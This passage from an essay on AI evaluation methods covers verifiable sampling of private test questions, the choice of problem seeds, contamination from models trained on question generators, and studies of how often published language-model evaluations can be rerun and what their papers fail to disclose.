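*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses a similar problem. The owner of a private test wants to show outsiders a random sample of its questions as evidence of quality, but could pick the best ones instead. In the paper's protocol, NoCherry, the owner hashes the questions, using a separate salt for each, and registers the hashes with several independent servers. A public randomness beacon, a network whose members jointly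 produce a new random number every few seconds, then determines which questions the owner must reveal. The owner can't predict the number when registering the hashes and can't change the questions afterward.

If the owner reveals each question with a probability of 10%, the sample will almost certainly include at least one faulty question if there are 50, but has only a 10% chance of including it if there is just one. The owner could also register the same questions several times and show only the draw that reveals the fewest faulty ones. For a test of 1,000 questions with 10 faulty ones, making five draws instead of one raises the chance of getting a draw that avoids them all from 35% to 88%. NoCherry therefore accepts only one registration under a name that the owner and the auditor have agreed on in advance.

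Evaluators could use a beacon to choose seeds too. They would publish the hash of a secret number, wait for the beacon's next value, and hash the secret number together with that value to get the problem seed. The seed would stay private, and evaluators couldn't pick it for its results as long as they committed to a single secret number in a public place. Otherwise, they could repeat the process until they got a favourable seed.

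For models with downloadable weights, the seed could be a hash of the weights. The developer couldn't then train on the resulting problems without changing the weights and therefore the seed, but could still make many slightly different copies of the model and release the one whose problems happen to be easiest for it. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) addresses the same conflict in tests of computer hardware, where a published seed shows a dishonest producer which errors the check will miss. It computes the check from a hash of the claimed output, so the check doesn't exist until the output is final. An AI evaluator can't use the output this way, because the model needs the problem before it can answer.

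### Models that learn the generator

All these precautions protect particular problems. Comparing scores on public and private seeds will show no gap if a model has learned to solve everything the generator can produce. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by which safeguards it gets past. Keeping a test private stops only the most direct kind, in which the test questions are in the training data. It does not prevent what they call distributional contamination, in which the questions are new but the model knows the pattern.

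Angulo and colleagues list new instances from a published generator as one remedy. This works if the model has learned the pattern only with certain values, but not if it was trained on the generator itself, as the small model was with ArgGYM. Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could memorise their templates without having seen a particular instance.

Srivastava and colleagues reply that learning a general method is real learning, and that their benchmark is meant to measure it. This is a good answer if the claim is that a model can do the task itself, such as solving Sudoku puzzles. It is weaker if readers take the score as a measure of general reasoning. A developer who trains on the generator may raise the score without improving much else, and readers can't tell from the score whether that has happened.

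Practice on a generator can also produce skills that transfer. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks in which an AI agent has to discover better machine-learning algorithms. The researchers tuned the agent's prompts on different numbers of these tasks. Prompts tuned on a wider range of tasks worked better both on new tasks from the generator and in domains left out of the tuning. The improvement in the left-out domains showed transfer beyond the generator, which testing with a new seed alone could not have shown.

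Angulo and colleagues suggest that evaluators decide before scoring which changes to a question should leave the tested skill intact, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra sentence, and then report the scores on the original and changed questions with their uncertainty. A drop larger than chance would explain is evidence, but not proof, that the model relied on the familiar form, because the changes may also have made the questions harder.

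The cause of a drop in scores can be unclear. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, models scored 3.1 points lower on generated instances than on the original questions, which have been public for years. Memorised English wording is unlikely to be the main cause, because the drop should then have been largest in English. It was smallest there, at 1.7 points (95% interval −0.6 to 4.0), and largest in Russian, at 5.5 points.

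The most direct way to test whether a model has learned particular templates is to keep other templates private. Suppose a test like *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* had 80 public templates and 20 private ones. If templates varied as much as they did in that study, chance could produce a gap of up to about 11 points between the public and private scores. A model that scored 90% on new instances of the public templates and 70% on the private ones would clearly have an advantage on the public ones. A 5-point gap would be inconclusive, and drawing more instances would barely help.

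## How often published evaluations can be rerun

Some researchers study how often published evaluations can be rerun by taking a sample of papers and trying to run their code. This takes so much work that the samples are small. Others read papers and repositories and record what is missing. This method can cover hundreds of papers, but it can't show that the code would run or give the same scores.

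### From 85 papers to five working studies

Angermeir and colleagues looked at papers from the 2024 editions of two leading software-engineering conferences, ICSE and ASE. They took the 78 ICSE papers that reported experiments with language models such as GPT, and added seven from ASE that had earned an ACM badge for their code and data. Few of the 85 made it to the end:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
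| Reported experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Seemed to have complete code and data that would run | 18 |
| Ran | 5 |
| Gave fully reproducible results | 0 |

Most of the papers that dropped out did so before anyone ran any code. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had too little to use.

Five of the researchers reran the studies. They put each one in a container, supplied missing library versions and fixed faults where this wouldn't change the experiment. They wanted to test the published material independently, so they didn't ask the original authors for help. A study could therefore fail even if its authors would have sent the missing script on request.

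They ran each experiment up to 30 times or until it had cost about $500. From the scores, they estimated the range that contains the middle 95% of results, using a Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the observed scores at random. If the original score fell inside the range, they counted that score as likely to be reproducible.

This standard is slightly stricter than it sounds, because even an exact repeat of the experiment can score above the highest rerun or below the lowest. If the original score were simply one more run, it would have a 2 in 31 chance, or about 6.5%, of being the highest or lowest of the 31 scores and falling outside the range. In a study that reports 32 scores, a perfect rerun should miss about two of them, so the size of the misses is more informative than the fact that no study reproduced fully.

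### The five outcomes

| What the study tested | Runs | Original scores inside the range | What the rerun team had to choose or rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other programming languages | 15 | Neither of 2 | Model version, software to run five languages |
| Summarising code | 30 | None | Model version, library versions, how to start the main experiment |
| Writing search patterns (regular expressions) from descriptions | 30 | 5 of 26 | Model version, the missing evaluation code |
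| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | 30 | About two-thirds | Model version, library versions |
| Parsing log files | 30 | 25 of 32 | Nothing for these scores, though the code for a third metric was missing |

The translation study had the largest gap. Its paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but the reruns gave a range of 45.6% to 55.3%. For Go programs, the paper reported 85.5% and the reruns gave a range of 50.1% to 54.5%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The paper didn't say which version of GPT-4 it had used, so Angermeir and colleagues guessed gpt-4-0613. They also rebuilt the software that runs the translated programs. Either the model version or the rebuilt software could have lowered the scores, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which one did.

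Rerunning the code-summary study changed its advice as well as its numbers. The paper proposed a way of adding information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns, this still slightly beat the ordinary prompt for Java but did worse for Python and PHP. The team could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has since retired the model used for most of the original work.

Angermeir and colleagues report that most scores changed when the study of search patterns was rerun, but its general trends held. As an example, they note that the model still did better with ten attempts at a problem than with one. That trend is weak evidence of reproducibility, because extra attempts can't lower the chance that at least one succeeds.

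The security study did better partly because its results varied so much. With one prompt, the share of the model's warnings that were correct ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs. The original figure of 75.2% fell inside that range, but so would almost any figure the paper could plausibly have reported. In the log-parsing study, most scores barely moved between runs, and the reported scores that fell outside the range of the reruns were close to it. The largest miss that the team lists was a reported score of 0.857, compared with a lowest rerun score of 0.912.

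The log-parsing study was also the only one of the five for which the team didn't mention having to choose a model version. This fits the advice to record the exact version, but one study isn't enough to show that recording it made the difference. The team compared several features of the five studies, including badges and fixed versions, and found none that were associated with better results. Five studies are too few for that comparison or for estimating a success rate. Even if 45% of such studies were fully reproducible, there would be a 5% chance of all five failing.

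### Why the other studies didn't run

The team listed the obstacles it met in the 18 studies that had looked ready to run. Some studies had several:

| Obstacle | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 | Absent scripts, code that calls modules nobody published |
| Unpinned dependencies | 6 | No library versions, or versions that conflict |
| Code faults | 5 | Variables without values, file paths from the author's own computer |
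| Retired models | 5 | OpenAI no longer offered the model |
| Poor documentation | 4 | Missing or incomplete instructions |
| Code that would not execute | 2 | |
| No error handling | 2 | A long experiment stops at the first failed request |
| Retired external service | 1 | |

Model retirement is the only one of these problems specific to commercial language models. The authors could have prevented most of the others by asking a colleague to run the code on a clean computer before publication.

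The papers often didn't include the missing details. Eight of the 85 didn't identify the model beyond a label such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Only 29 gave the temperature, and 50 gave the prompts or prompt templates. Of the 18 studies that looked ready to rerun, ten didn't specify the exact model version in their code.

A later study in another field had more success. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) found 104 papers on using language models to check software vulnerabilities. Outsiders could access code or data for 59 of them, and Chen tried to run a sample of 18 of these. Ten completed their intended workflow as published, and one more did after repairs to its software environment.

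The two studies used different tests. Chen counted the 11 of 18 programs that finished, whether or not they gave the published numbers, while Angermeir and colleagues got five of 18 studies to run and then compared the scores. Because both samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 36% to 83% for Chen's rate and from 10% to 53% for Angermeir's, so even the difference between the rates is uncertain. Both samples also leave out papers with no usable code, and including them would lower both rates.

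### Badges in practice

ACM gives an "available" badge to papers whose materials are in a permanent public archive. Its stricter "reusable" badge requires complete, working materials with enough documentation for others to build on them. Angermeir and colleagues examined papers with a reusable badge roughly a year after the award, and about half didn't meet these requirements. Some lacked files or adequate instructions, and others had code that didn't work.

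The team couldn't tell whether the reviewers had missed these faults or the materials had stopped working since the review. Most of the materials hadn't changed since the conferences, but the libraries and models they depend on may have. ACM also lets each conference decide how to conduct its reviews, so the same badge can reflect different amounts of checking.

A larger survey suggests what badges do and don't catch. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and recorded warning signs such as missing scripts and unclear licences. Only 13.3% of the papers had none. In 2025, 34 of the 169 papers had a badge, and the survey's counts give these rates:

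| Warning sign in 2025 papers | With a badge | Without a badge |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete code | 21% | 34% |
| Legal or access barriers | 18% | 46% |
| Incomplete description of the software environment | 12% | 24% |
| Missing version numbers | 50% | 39% |

Papers with badges had fewer problems of the first three kinds. Versions were missing more often in these papers, but that difference could be chance, since only 34 papers had badges. One likely reason badges don't help with missing versions is that an unpinned library causes no trouble while reviewers are testing the code. The table can't show that the reviews reduced the other problems, because careful authors may be more likely to apply for a badge.

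Siddiq and colleagues also write that over 40% of the "functional" materials from 2024 and 2025 fail within months. They inspected the repositories without running the code, so they seem to have inferred this figure from the warning signs rather than measured it.

Among the sampled papers, the share with code problems fell from 44% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while the share with missing versions rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. Part of the change may come from the sample, which drew on many journals and conferences at first but mainly on three top conferences from 2024.

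### What papers on multi-step systems leave out

The more parts a system has, the more its evaluators need to record. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, examined 55 papers on systems that work in several steps. Some search a collection of documents before answering, some are agents that use tools, and others pass text through a chain of prompts. For each paper, they checked whether eight items were present, partly present or missing, counting linked repositories as well as the text. The first three columns below show how often each item was fully present, and the last shows how often it was missing or incomplete across all 55 papers, where they give a figure:

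| Item | Document search | Agents | Prompt chains | Missing overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for the system | 72% | 64% | 69% | |
| Prompts or criteria for judging | 48% | 31% | 44% | 37% |
| Judge model and settings | 59% | 42% | 53% | 27% |
| Document collection or index | 75% | 18% | 21% | |
| Tools and their interfaces | 22% | 61% | 19% | 34% |
| Records of intermediate steps | 18% | 29% | 21% | 61% |
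| Scoring procedure | 45% | 37% | 41% | |
| Seeds, number of runs or sampling method | 12% | 17% | 14% | 75% |

The percentages are probably approximate, because the paper lists 15 document-search systems, and 72% of 15 is 10.8. Some low figures may be harmless. For example, an agent that doesn't search a document collection has no collection to publish.

The last row is harder to excuse, because evaluators can always report how many times they ran the test, even if they used a hosted model and may have no sampling seed to report. Without records of the intermediate steps, an outsider who sees a wrong answer can't tell whether the agent searched badly, misused a tool or misread a correct result.

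Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to work out the complete setup of 20 of these evaluations from the papers and appendices alone, and report success with two. Even two may be too many, because they required a complete model configuration and their breakdown shows no paper with a full model specification. But they ignored the linked code in this exercise, and it may contain prompts and settings that the papers omit. Someone rerunning an evaluation would start with the repository, so two in 20 is a poor estimate of how many reruns would succeed.

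One proposal is a one-page form with ten fields, from the model version to the number of runs, that authors would complete when they publish. The form would make missing details easier to see, but it couldn't restore access to a retired model.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Agent evaluations are hard to compare even when they use the same benchmark. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe finding two SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon on the two reports and the benchmark's repository and learned that the evaluators had used different scaffolds and that the official scaffold had changed in the meantime, but they still couldn't decide which score to cite.

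They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, whose questions need no tools or repeated turns. A single auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields, according to how much it disclosed:

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and container | 0.44 | Not applicable |
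| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its container image by digest, although a digest is only a single line of text.

The gap between the averages exaggerates how much harder the agent benchmarks are to rerun. Much of the gap comes from the marks for reporting cost, which helps readers interpret a score but isn't needed to repeat a test. These marks also seem inconsistent. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero even though it reported the training time and hardware for one of its models. If only the benchmark details and model settings count, the averages are 0.56 for agent benchmarks and 0.75 for static ones.

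Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor could move two or three marks in either direction. If three marks for agent papers moved by half a point, the average for agent papers would change by less than 0.04. The choice of papers probably matters more. The auditor scored two papers from only an abstract and a repository's instructions. All twelve papers introduced benchmarks, and someone who runs SWE-bench today may disclose much more than its creators did.

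A paper could get full marks for its settings by describing every setting of a model that no longer exists, so a high mark doesn't mean that a rerun would succeed. A low mark means only that outsiders can't tell what the evaluators did, and the original experiment may still have been careful.

### Reruns of generated tests

Outsiders have also revisited a few tests with generated problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues built from 100 grade-school templates, using the 5,000 published questions rather than generating new ones. The original study tested 25 models, 21 of them with downloadable weights. Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of those 21 but couldn't configure the last one on their hardware. They left out the other four, all OpenAI models, for practical and financial reasons.

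This success rate is much higher than in the software-engineering studies, probably because the questions were available as finished files and the weights were still online. Długosz and colleagues also published the commit hash of every model they used.

The new analysis differs from the original study mainly in how it interprets the results. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that models did worse on the generated questions than on the 100 originals, and took this as a sign that the models weren't really reasoning. The new analysis accounted for the similarity between questions from the same template and found a significant change for only eight of the 20 models, though that is still more than the one in 20 that chance would typically produce. For the other 12, the test may have been too small to detect a real drop.

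Długosz and colleagues also found that the generated questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although the original paper said the range didn't increase significantly. When they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models, so some of the lost marks may reflect harder arithmetic. Because the questions are public, anyone could have found the larger numbers without running a model.

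A second case shows why a rerun should include a check of the problems. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The researchers kept the boat at three seats as they added pairs. But Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that a three-seat boat can't carry more than five pairs across under those rules. Any model would fail the larger puzzles, and a rerun with the same settings would have reproduced the failures. A solver in the generator, like the one Srivastava and colleagues use to skip impossible boards, would have caught the mistake.

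Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles and ran each size ten times. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but it struggled with five pairs and three seats. The original paper's other disputed result, on the Tower of Hanoi, held up better, as the model still began to fail at around eight disks even when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

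The researchers used a different model, so they couldn't show that the models in the original study would have solved the corrected river puzzles. They also had to estimate the original success rates from graphs, because the Apple paper didn't include the numbers. A small results file would have let them compare the rates exactly.

*DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, reports results for eight models on 20 sets of problems generated from different seeds. About 95% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between models and test conditions, and little came from the choice of seed. This is encouraging, but the figure would also be high if the models differed so widely that a shift of several points between seeds added little to the total variation. The figure covers only the easy problems, and the benchmark's own developers ran the test, so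 it doesn't show whether outsiders could get the harness to work.

None of these studies tested whether seeded problems make an evaluation easier to rerun. A seed and generator could replace a missing problem file, but they wouldn't have removed most of the obstacles in the 18 software-engineering studies, such as retired models and unpinned libraries. *InfiniteScienceGym*, which uses seeded problems, claims exact reproducibility for the problems but only partial reproducibility for the models' results.

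Researchers could measure the benefit of seeded problems by trying to rerun evaluations from the same year that tested the same models, some with seeded problems and some with fixed ones. They would also have to compare how well the papers in each group recorded their model versions and libraries. Otherwise, a higher success rate for the seeded evaluations might only mean that people who publish their seeds are more careful about everything else.
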